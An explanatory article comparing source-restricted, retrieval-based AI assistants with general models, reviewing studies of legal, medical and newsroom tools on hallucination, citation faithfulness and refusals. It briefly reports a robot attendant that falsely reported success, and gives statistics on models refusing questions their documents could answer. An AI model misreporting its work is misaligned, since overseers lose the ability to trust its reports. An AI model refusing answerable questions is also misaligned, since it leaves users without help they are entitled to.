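# Are source-restricted, narrow AI assistants safer than general models?

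## Four ways to restrict an assistant

A source-restricted assistant is an AI system instructed or built to answer only from a chosen set of documents (its corpus), such as a newspaper's archive or a country's clinical guidelines. Other assistants are restricted by subject and will discuss only medicines, for example. A general model, by contrast, is a language model trained on broad data and offered for any task, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, and so how to answer a question.

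Companies sell restricted assistants to law firms, hospitals, businesses and newspaper readers, often with the promise that they are safer than a general chatbot. "Safer" could mean that the assistant makes fewer false statements, gives less help to someone planning harm, is harder to use for manipulation, holds less dangerous knowledge, or takes fewer actions without a person's approval. A limit that helps with one of these may not help with the others, and its effects depend largely on which part of the system it restricts.

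### Training, sources, topics and actions

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines from the leaflets in the box. EU law requires a leaflet for every medicine on the market. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* (Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues, 2026) notes that these leaflets often run past 2,000 words of small print. A patient might well prefer to ask the assistant. The hospital could restrict it in four places.

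Developers can restrict what a model learns by data filtering, which means removing chosen material from the training data. A model trained only on medicine leaflets could not explain how to pick a lock, however someone phrased the question, but it could hardly hold a conversation either. Ten thousand leaflets contain about 20 million words, whereas *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports that the model inside a comparable health chatbot was trained on billions of text samples on diverse topics. It is cheaper to start from a general model and add specialised training. In *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot*, Elangovan, Ong and colleagues (2025) describe Med-Pal, a medicines chatbot they made in Singapore. They took Mistral-7B, a small general model, and trained it further on 1,100 pharmacist-written questions and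 answers about 110 common drugs. This further training, known as fine-tuning, changes how a model tends to answer but is not designed to delete anything, so Med-Pal may still have whatever Mistral-7B had learned about other subjects.

The hospital could instead restrict the documents the assistant consults, which would exclude forum posts and hoax sites. This doesn't change the model's training, and the leaflets may still omit information, such as a newly discovered side effect.

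A topic restriction limits which questions the assistant will answer. Med-Pal also has one. Software scans each question before it reaches the model, and each answer afterwards, for banned subjects such as illegal drug use and banned phrases such as "buy online without prescription". On the hospital's assistant, a filter that checked only the subject would turn away requests for tax advice or a school essay, but it would let through a question about sedating someone without their noticing, because the question is about medicines.

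Last, the hospital could restrict what the system does. A leaflet assistant that only returns text is a tool, because a person still takes every action; one that reorders prescriptions or edits records by itself is closer to an agent. Hospitals have begun to look at systems that act by themselves. Kim, Windle and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-based multi-agent architecture for multifunctional robotic health attendant (RHA)*, used a general model to control a wheeled robot in an empty patient room, where it delivered objects, kept records, monitored the room, gave medication reminders and did patient education. With longer sequences of actions, the robot skipped steps and in some cases falsely reported success. Limiting its patient education to approved leaflets would not restrict its movement around the ward.

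### From a question to a cited answer

Most source-restricted assistants rely on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined two kinds of memory. One is what the model learned in training and can state without consulting a document. The other is a separate store of documents, which a developer can replace to update the answers. RAG was designed to use both memories together, but developers of source-restricted assistants use it to try to keep the model from answering from its training.

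Before any patient asks the hospital's assistant a question, software splits the leaflets into passages, often a paragraph each, and indexes them. A simple index records which words occur in which passage. A more elaborate one stores an embedding of each passage, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The assistant for surgical patients in *Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot* uses lists of 3,072 numbers.

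Then a patient types: can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets? The software computes an embedding $u$ for the question and compares it with the embedding $v$ of each passage by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which approaches 1 as the two lists come to point in the same direction. It keeps the best few passages (the surgical assistant keeps up to five). With luck, the top one here is the part of the ibuprofen leaflet about taking other medicines. The software pastes these passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, together with the question and an instruction. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the step as

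$$r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q),$$

where $q$ is the question, $D_k$ the $k$ retrieved passages, $i$ the instruction, $\oplus$ the joining of texts, $G$ the model and $r$ its response. Their sample instruction includes the sentence "You should only use the following documents." The model writes its answer, and the product adds links to the passages so that the patient can check it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of AI tools for legal research, compare all this to letting the model sit an open-book exam where it used to sit a closed-book one.

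Two parts of this pipeline restrict the assistant, and the search is much the stricter of the two because it cannot return a page outside the corpus. Ordinary software enforces this limit, and designers can use it to tighten the search further. According to the launch statement in infoDOCKET's *Experimental Research Tools* (2024), The Washington Post's reader chatbot gives no answer if no article meets a set relevance threshold. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a hospital system for checking prescriptions that replaces similarity search with a lookup of the official package insert by drug code, so it cannot retrieve a passage just because the wording is similar.

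The instruction to use only the documents is part of the prompt, and the model may not follow it. An and colleagues found that models given this instruction often added information from their own memory. When Kirchsteiger and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer only from a real medicine leaflet, some responses still contained information that the leaflet did not support. They then reworded the prompts to tell the model to return "None" where the leaflet had no answer.

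Their final test covered ten leaflets, with 36 items to extract from each. The model got 20 of the 36 items right in all ten leaflets. It scored 0.20 out of 1 on precautions, 0.30 on interactions and 0.40 on side effects, mostly because it grouped information wrongly or left some out. These scores are rough because the test used ten leaflets and all-or-nothing marking, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But patients would most want to ask about these sections, and restricting the source did not make the answers complete. Faithfulness, or how far the documents support an answer's claims, is separate from whether the answer is right.

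### The general model underneath

Nearly all of these products write their answers with a general model that another company trained. The patient chatbots in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, each confined to one German guideline on a rheumatic disease, run on GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Only retrieval and the standing instructions in the prompt make them rheumatology chatbots.

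Newsroom chatbots have the same structure. Several newspapers now offer an assistant that answers only from the paper's own reporting. Writing in *The Washington Post*, Langsner, one of the paper's product managers, explains that Ask The Post AI runs on Llama, Meta's family of open models. Its predecessor, Climate Answers, ran on OpenAI's GPT, and the Post's technology chief told Nieman Lab (2024) that the underlying model was relatively interchangeable. In *Meet SEEK, our AI chatbot built on 17 years of reporting* (2025), VERA Files, a fact-checking newsroom in the Philippines, names Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the model that writes the answers and warns readers that it may hallucinate.

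FT Strategies' *Ask FT*, from the Financial Times's consulting arm, describes the newspaper's chatbot as "trained exclusively on FT content", without "prior tool knowledge". Yet Newstex's *The Financial Times transforms archive access with Ask FT* reports that the tool uses Claude 3, which Anthropic trained on far more than the FT. The description may be accurate about what the tool searches, but it cannot be accurate about what the model learned.

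LiveChatAI's help page *Restrict AI Responses to Data Sources* tells business customers that AI models have general world knowledge by default, and describes a checkbox for restricting the chatbot to their own data. The company promises that the chatbot will "stick strictly to your data" when the box is ticked. Otherwise, it may fill gaps with what the model learned in training, which remains in the model whether or not the box is ticked.

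The hospital's leaflet assistant still has whatever its general model learned about chemistry, programming and persuasion. It also has the useful safety training that the model's developer gave it. The hospital also depends on that developer. Karen De la Hoz and Pablo Manrique of the Colombian news site La Silla Vacía recall in GIJN's *What We Learned Building a Chatbot for La Silla Vacía's Newsroom Archive* that a prompt for correcting style worked in April 2023 but stopped working in May because the model had changed without warning. A restriction written as a prompt could fail the same way.

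Some assistants do not use a general model to compose their answers. LaBot, a Chilean newsroom's chatbot that ran from 2017 to 2023, let readers pick from questions that journalists had anticipated and gave answers that journalists had written. Spotlight PA, a Pennsylvania newsroom, built its 2024 election assistant around prepared question-and-answer pairs. *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming a Newsbot*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that outside testers judged the assistant relatively safe. Their main lesson was that it is hard to balance that safety against usefulness.

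### The safety claim at its strongest

Makers of restricted assistants make this claim with some confidence. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's legal research tool. A hallucination here is a false claim, or a false claim that a source supports something. LexisNexis, a rival of Thomson Reuters, advertised answers from a "closed universe of authoritative content". Magesh and colleagues collected both statements before testing the products. In June 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, launched a chatbot that draws only on the 12,000 publishers it rates as reliable (NewsGuard, 2026). The company also promises that no hoax from Russian or Chinese disinformation networks will get into the chatbot's answers.

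These promises rest on a decent argument. A general chatbot goes wrong partly because it uses bad sources and partly because it guesses when it has no source. NewsGuard counts 6.3 million articles that a single Russian operation published in 2025 to spread 207 false claims, and a system that searches the open web will come across some of them. Vetting the corpus addresses the problem of bad sources, and declining to answer when the search finds nothing addresses the guessing. Readers can catch remaining errors by following the citations, and a publisher that stands behind its articles will correct them.

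GIJN's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting* compares two chatbots' answers to the question of who ordered the killing of Sir Henry Wilson in London in 1922. The Post's chatbot replied that it could not generate an answer, while ChatGPT named Michael Collins as the likely culprit, a highly contentious claim. The article also describes drawbacks of the approach. A journalism professor found that Ask FT seemed unable to answer how many cars Tesla sold in 2024. Rai, the chatbot of the Philippine site Rappler, missed the latest stories for several weeks because its update function had broken. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard points out that an archive full of scandals about some branch of government will give a skewed picture of that branch, even if every story in it is true.

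The makers' claims about competing models also deserve some suspicion. NewsGuard reports that the eleven leading models spread false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time, but it tested them on claims that its own staff had already picked out and debunked. The figure therefore measures performance on hard cases, and NewsGuard sells the alternative. By contrast, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports in its headline that the chatbots "did surprisingly well".

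These promises are nearly all about false statements. Concluding that an assistant is safe in general requires a further assumption. An and colleagues hypothesized that if the documents contain nothing harmful, the answers should be safer too, but their experiments gave evidence against this.

### Three comparisons

"Safer than a general model" can describe three quite different comparisons.

The simplest approach is to test one model with and without the restriction. *Development and Evaluation of an Augmented Artificial Intelligence Model for Urogynecology Queries* compared ChatGPT with a version given a specialist association's patient leaflets. Specialists preferred the version with leaflets in 81% of cases. Because both versions used the same model, the leaflets probably explain the preference. A result like this gives the hospital a reason to add leaflets to whatever model it has.

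Retrieved documents can improve a hospital's model without making it better than the best general model, because the hospital's model may be weak to begin with. A buyer who sees only the improvement might therefore choose the wrong product. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* compares a small Llama model with and without retrieved documents, and also with ChatGPT. Health experts rated the small model's instructions 4.94 for completeness without the documents and 5.94 with them, and ChatGPT's 6.55, though such ratings are poorly suited to fine distinctions. The documents improved the small model's completeness, but its gains in correctness and clarity could be chance. They brought it roughly level with ChatGPT, with no sign of a lead.

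Comparisons between products also go out of date. Magesh and colleagues found that the legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general model from 2023 that newer models have long since surpassed. This finding doesn't show how the tools would compare with a current model, particularly one with web search or its own legal database. And even if a general model outperforms the legal tools today, restricting that same model might still improve it.

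The last comparison is between a market in which people mostly use restricted tools and one in which they mostly use general agents. This comparison depends on who uses which tools and what people do when a tool refuses a request. NewsGuard's chatbot protects only the people who choose it, and Stelter, in *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*, expects that persuading them may be difficult. The categories are also becoming less distinct. According to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*, POLITICO is testing a service that puts its energy reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Readers can therefore have a trusted source without a restricted assistant. And while some newsrooms offer readers a cautious archive chatbot, Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, describes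 publishers in four countries that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check the news itself.

Testing a single product can't settle that comparison. The hospital's assistant might pass every test, partly by declining questions the leaflets don't cover. But patients would still want answers to those questions, and they could probably ask ChatGPT on the same phone.

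## Faithfulness to sources and how it fails

An answer from the hospital's assistant can be unfaithful, meaning that the leaflets do not support it, or incorrect, meaning that it is false whatever the leaflets contain. Restricting the sources is mainly a way to improve faithfulness. It helps with correctness only as far as the documents are right, up to date and relevant to the question.

A hypothetical painkiller shows how an answer can be faithful to its source and still be unsafe. The leaflet in the hospital's corpus gives a limit of four tablets a day, with instructions to take them with food and a warning against use by anyone who has had a stomach ulcer. But it is an old edition, and the manufacturer has since lowered the limit to three. The leaflet also omits that the drug makes blood pressure tablets less effective and is dangerous with alcohol.

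| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The leaflet supports the claim** | "Take the tablets with food." | "You can take four tablets a day." |
| **The leaflet does not support the claim** | "They can weaken your blood pressure tablets." | "They are safe with alcohol." |

An assistant that was always faithful to the leaflet would make only the claims in the top row, and one of those could harm a patient. It would also leave out the warning about blood pressure tablets, which a general model might well have given from its training.

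### Scoring an answer by hand

The usual measure of faithfulness is the share of claims that are supported. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes citation precision as the average correctness of the citations, and citation recall as the share of all statements that carry an accurate citation.

Suppose the search returns two passages from the painkiller leaflet. Passage A covers doses and warnings, and passage B covers storage. The assistant then writes an answer with five claims.

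| Claim | Passage cited | Leaflet supports it? | True? | Citation supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four tablets a day | A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Take with food | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not after a stomach ulcer | B | Yes, in A | Yes | No |
| Weakens blood pressure tablets | None | No | Yes | No citation |
| Safe with alcohol | B | No | No | No |

The scores are

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{3}{5},\qquad \text{correctness}=\frac{3}{5},\qquad \text{citation precision}=\frac{2}{4},\qquad \text{citation recall}=\frac{2}{5}.$$

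The faithfulness and correctness scores are equal here, but different claims count toward each. A buyer who saw only "60% faithful" would not learn that the dose was out of date.

These scores also depend on the grading rules. The grading instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, don't require citations for introductory phrases or restatements of the question. They also accept a cited passage that supports only some of a claim's key points. A stricter grader would reject that passage, so precision figures from different studies may not be comparable.

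Many tests instead fail the whole answer if any claim is unsupported. If each claim independently has probability $p$ of being supported, an answer with $n$ claims passes with probability $p^n$. At $p=0.95$, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with twenty claims only 36%. Long answers therefore score much worse on these tests, even if each claim is just as likely to be supported.

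### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first preregistered test of commercial AI tools for legal research. They wrote or collected 202 queries and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the evaluation, so that they couldn't pick the questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One of these was a request for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

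Between March and May 2024, the researchers ran these queries on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and GPT-4. They scored every response by hand. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original label on 85% of a sample of 48 responses.

A whole response counts as hallucinated if it contains even one false claim or false attribution to a source. It counts as accurate if it is correct and has valid citations for its key claims, and as incomplete if it doesn't answer the question or gives correct information without a source. The citations must also be to law that still applies, so even a faithful summary of an overruled case counts as a hallucination. The painkiller answer would count as hallucinated because of its first claim alone.

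| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | just over one in six |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three, which is evidence for retrieval, though weaker than it looks. GPT-4 had no documents to consult, and the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably encouraged it to guess. And when they excluded incomplete answers, the responses from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

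Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Because one false statement is enough to fail a response, length may explain part of Westlaw's poor score, but a lawyer still has to check the whole answer.

Both companies disputed the findings. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal technology site, reports Thomson Reuters's claim that its internal tests had shown a lower rate, and quotes a legal blog's complaint that the companies had not made their internal data public. Some of the other objections are fair. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates do not represent a lawyer's ordinary work. They tested products from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation soon afterwards. Still, the companies had advertised tools that avoided hallucinations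 or brought them close to zero, and the study is enough to show that this was untrue at the time.

### Where the answers went wrong

The legal tools displayed the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answers and work out the likely causes of errors. An error often had several causes.

The search sometimes missed the right passage, which contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. A query about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in prosecutions for morally wrongful acts, led the tool to a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term with similar wording. Ask Practical Law AI, when asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The issue was negligence, but recognizing that before searching requires some legal reasoning.

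A search engine can also return something when nothing relevant exists. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Its answer was nonsense even though it cited a real case, probably chosen because the text contained the word "judge" many times and a plaintiff called William Luther.

In other responses, the tools found a document on the right subject that no longer applied or that applied elsewhere. Lexis+ AI described a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overturned that rule. Vetting the corpus would not have prevented this, because both cases are authentic and a legal database has to keep overruled decisions. A newspaper archive likewise keeps earlier accounts of an event alongside later ones.

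The model can also misread a passage that is relevant and current. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. In one answer from Westlaw's tool, the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* was described as holding that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money, but the court held the opposite. In a case about the online game Second Life, the tool credited the court with recognising players' intellectual property, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

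Cases where the model's own memory overrides the documents are harder to catch, because an outsider cannot see which of the two produced a sentence. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model trained on far more text about a general rule than about its exceptions may stick to the general rule even when the search retrieves an exception. Ask Practical Law AI seems to have done something similar when asked about abortion law. It presented the "undue burden" standard as current and cited three articles, all of which discuss the reversal of the decisions behind that standard. One had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The standard had been law for three decades, so the model's training data must have included a lot of text about it. But the model could have given the same answer by misreading the articles.

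Tests with invented documents avoid some of this uncertainty, because the model cannot have learned their contents in training. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models on such documents and included questions about people and things that appear nowhere in them. With about 128,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on questions that required finding and reading the right document, but it made up answers to 30.4% of the questions about people and things missing from the documents.

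### Citations attached after the answer

Even a citation that supports its claim may mislead readers about where the claim came from. A model can answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. They define a "faithful" citation more strictly than the measures above do, requiring that the passage both support the statement and have helped to cause it. If a model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and cites a document naming Berlin, the citation looks the same whether or not the model used the document.

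To look for post-rationalisation, the researchers tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained specifically to give cited answers. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a few words of its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added words gave no information, so a model that cited passages for their content should have ignored them. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it came from an unrelated document.

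The paper's abstract reports this as "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is the rate at which the model cited doctored passages in the most susceptible condition, not the share of its ordinary citations that were post-rationalised.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control that the original lacked. They measured how often a model cites the passage when nobody has added any words, and subtracted:

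$$\text{effect}=P(\text{cite}\mid\text{words added})-P(\text{cite}\mid\text{no words added}).$$

The control makes a big difference in one condition, where the researchers added words to passages that the model had already cited for some other statement. The model cited 79% to 90% of these altered passages somewhere in its answer. It cited all of them without the added words, because the researchers had selected them for that reason, so the added words did not raise the rate. This casts some doubt on a 55% figure that Wallat and colleagues reported for the same kind of passage.

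The effect persisted for relevant passages that the model had not cited. It was smaller than in the 2024 study, though the model and scoring rules were also different. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, moved its citation to the doctored passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited his biography. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead, even though the biography was still available to it.

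Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had made from the same model by rewarding it for correct final answers. This training did not make the citations more reliable. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B, another small model. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers) from one run into the other. If $L$ is the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence, the score for each copied part is

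$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}}-L_{\text{irrelevant}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that copying this one part into the run with the irrelevant document fully restored the tendency to cite. Copying a single attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another, typically restored only 10% to 30% of that tendency, so citing depended on many heads together. But where the question repeated a name from the document, such as "Uganda", copying the activation at that name was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that whether the model cites depends partly on matching names, and that this process is somewhat separate from finding the answer.

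All of this evidence comes from older or fairly small models. The planting experiments also show only that a few words can attract a citation, not that the original answer came from memory. In the Joker example, the first citation was a good one. A reader who opens the cited passage and finds the claim there has little reason to care how the citation arose. The evidence matters more for a company that uses citations to prove that an answer came from its approved documents, because citations can't prove that.

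Westlaw's tool may be a commercial example. Magesh and colleagues noticed that it sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations in a second pass and suppresses any case that Westlaw has flagged as no longer good law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations removes the citation but leaves the bad claim in the answer.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

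Models have improved greatly since the Stanford study, and newer tests directly measure how well they keep to a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes one such test from Google. Each question comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use nothing else. Two other models judge the response, which fails if it contains any unsupported claim or doesn't properly address the request.

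Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2%, followed by several models near 70%, including GPT-5. If a typical response contained ten independent claims, a score of 74% would mean that about 97% of individual claims were supported, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The scores are also imprecise, since the two judge models agreed with human raters on only 76% and 72% of a sample of 320 responses. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the scores describe the models of late 2025.

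Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on answering factual questions from memory (76.4% against 63.2%), but about five points lower on keeping to a document, at 69.0%. A developer who moves a restricted product to a newer, more knowledgeable model can't assume that it will follow the documents more closely.

Giving a model more text to read seems to make its answers less faithful. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that with 200,000 tokens of documents, even the best model tested fabricated answers at least 10% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes randomness from the model's choice of words, did not reliably help. Higher temperatures gave better scores for fabrication and for reading the right document in 53% of cases. Most restricted assistants retrieve only a few relevant passages, which avoids the problem of length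 but risks missing the one that matters.

Tests of finished products are rarer. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads and cites them. In July and August 2025, they gave it up to 300 articles, court filings and papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, and the same kinds of material to ChatGPT and Gemini. 13% of NotebookLM's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini.

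NotebookLM's apparent advantage comes from only 40 responses, all annotated by one person. NotebookLM's share is two responses out of 15, so the gap could be chance. The study also can't isolate the effect of restricting the sources, because all three tools were given documents and they differed in both the underlying model and how they handled the files.

In the study, the tools rarely invented names or numbers. They mostly added unsupported remarks about a document's purpose or audience, or presented someone's opinion as fact. For example, one answer stated as fact a senator's view that TikTok was dangerous. A fact-checker who looked up only names and dates would miss these errors.

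Assistants that search the open web may also cite sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by commercial models and research agents were fabricated. It also cites an earlier benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In a restricted assistant, ordinary software can rule out fabricated addresses by creating links only to documents in the corpus. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers are accurate. LexisNexis promised roughly the same thing after the Stanford study, when it said that its linked citations, rather than its answers, were free of hallucinations.

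### Declining to answer

The easiest way to avoid unsupported claims is to make fewer claims. An assistant that refuses every question is perfectly faithful, as *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out. In that study, instructions not to make anything up brought most models close to a perfect faithfulness score, but some of ChatGPT-5-mini's gain came from refusing questions that the documents answered. Cheng and colleagues guard against this by marking evasive responses as failures. In one of their examples, the request is for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the response says that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too".

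Refusals also complicate the Stanford results. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of all queries, a little over one in six, but Lexis+ AI gave incomplete responses to only 18% of queries, compared with 62% for Ask Practical Law AI. If the incomplete responses are left out, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, as did nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Ask Practical Law AI's overall rate was no higher because it answered fewer queries.

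The corpus is part of the explanation. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, while Lexis+ AI can search cases and statutes. A smaller corpus is easier to vet and keep current, but it contains answers to fewer questions.

A refusal is the right response when the documents contain no answer and a guess could hurt someone. The hospital would rather its assistant told a patient to ask a pharmacist than made up a dose. But instructing a model to refuse isn't enough to make it do so reliably. Khan and Bhuyan gave four closely related models the same passages and the same instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient, and the models abstained on 15% to 52% of questions. A buyer needs to know how often the assistant declines, how often it declines when the documents contain the answer, and how often it is wrong when it does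 answer, because a single hallucination rate doesn't show these separately.

### Whether people check

These errors would matter less if users read the sources, but telling users that the sources are trusted may make them less likely to do so. Thomson Reuters said of lawyers, in a passage advertising Ask Practical Law AI, that "they have to trust the content that AI serves up". Van Dort and Heuss cite earlier research in which even misleading explanations increased people's trust in AI answers. A list of respectable citations could plausibly do the same.

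In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's specialist legal AI assistant. The cases in the brief were real, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. In the passages of the ruling that LLRX reproduces, it found that the lawyer had submitted "false quotations and misleading legal arguments". He had relied on staff to supervise the AI's work, which the court held fell short of his duty as the attorney responsible.

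Lawyers who use general chatbots have repeatedly filed briefs citing cases that do not exist, an error anyone can catch by looking up the case name. A false quotation from a real case passes that check, because the case is in the database and appears to be about the right subject. To catch the error, someone has to open the case and look for the passage. Magesh and colleagues warned that such errors are potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A source restriction removes many of the errors that a quick check would catch, so those that remain need a slower check, which users may skip after seeing a hundred valid links in a row.

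Magesh and colleagues point out that a lawyer who verifies every proposition and citation also loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

*Farris* can't show how common this is, or whether the lawyer would have checked more carefully if the draft had come from ChatGPT. Researchers could test the second question by giving two groups of lawyers the same flawed answer, telling one group that it came from a specialist tool with vetted sources and the other that it came from a general chatbot, and counting how many in each group opened the cited cases.

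## Are specialised assistants more accurate than the best general models?

Either a specialised assistant or the strongest general model could plausibly give a doctor better answers. The specialised assistant has a vetted corpus, and its company has tuned it for one kind of user. The general model may be newer and better at reasoning, and it can usually search the web, so it no longer has to answer from memory as GPT-4 did in the Stanford legal study.

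The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, and it conflicts. In June 2026, two research groups published studies comparing general models with OpenEvidence, an assistant that uses RAG to answer doctors' questions from the medical literature. One group also tested UpToDate Expert AI, which belongs to an established clinical reference service. The general models did better in one study, and OpenEvidence did better in the other.

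### General models ahead

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models scored higher than clinical tools on two public tests. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version on 12 June 2026, with newer models and a test on real questions. The researchers, most of them at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, gave the general models web search and used three sets of questions.

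Five hundred of the questions were multiple-choice questions from MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Another 500 came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that awards points when an answer meets criteria written by physicians. The last 100 were queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital system's private version of GPT at work. Twelve doctors scored the answers to these queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three doctors scoring each answer without knowing which system had written it. For comparison, they also scored Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results.

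| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The benchmark scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The scores for real queries come from the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' criticisms and the researchers' replies.

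On MedQA, Claude's lead over OpenEvidence is only three questions out of 500. The real queries are better evidence. On these, all 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools, although they agreed poorly about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20, though most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

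Refusals may explain much of UpToDate's low average. It declined 19% of the real queries, while the three general models declined 1% to 3%. If the doctors gave each refusal the minimum score of 1, UpToDate's other 81 answers averaged

$$\frac{100\times 3.17-19\times 1}{81}\approx 3.7,$$

about level with the general models. If they gave refusals a 2, the figure would be 3.4. So a doctor who doesn't mind looking elsewhere for a fifth of the answers might lose little by using UpToDate.

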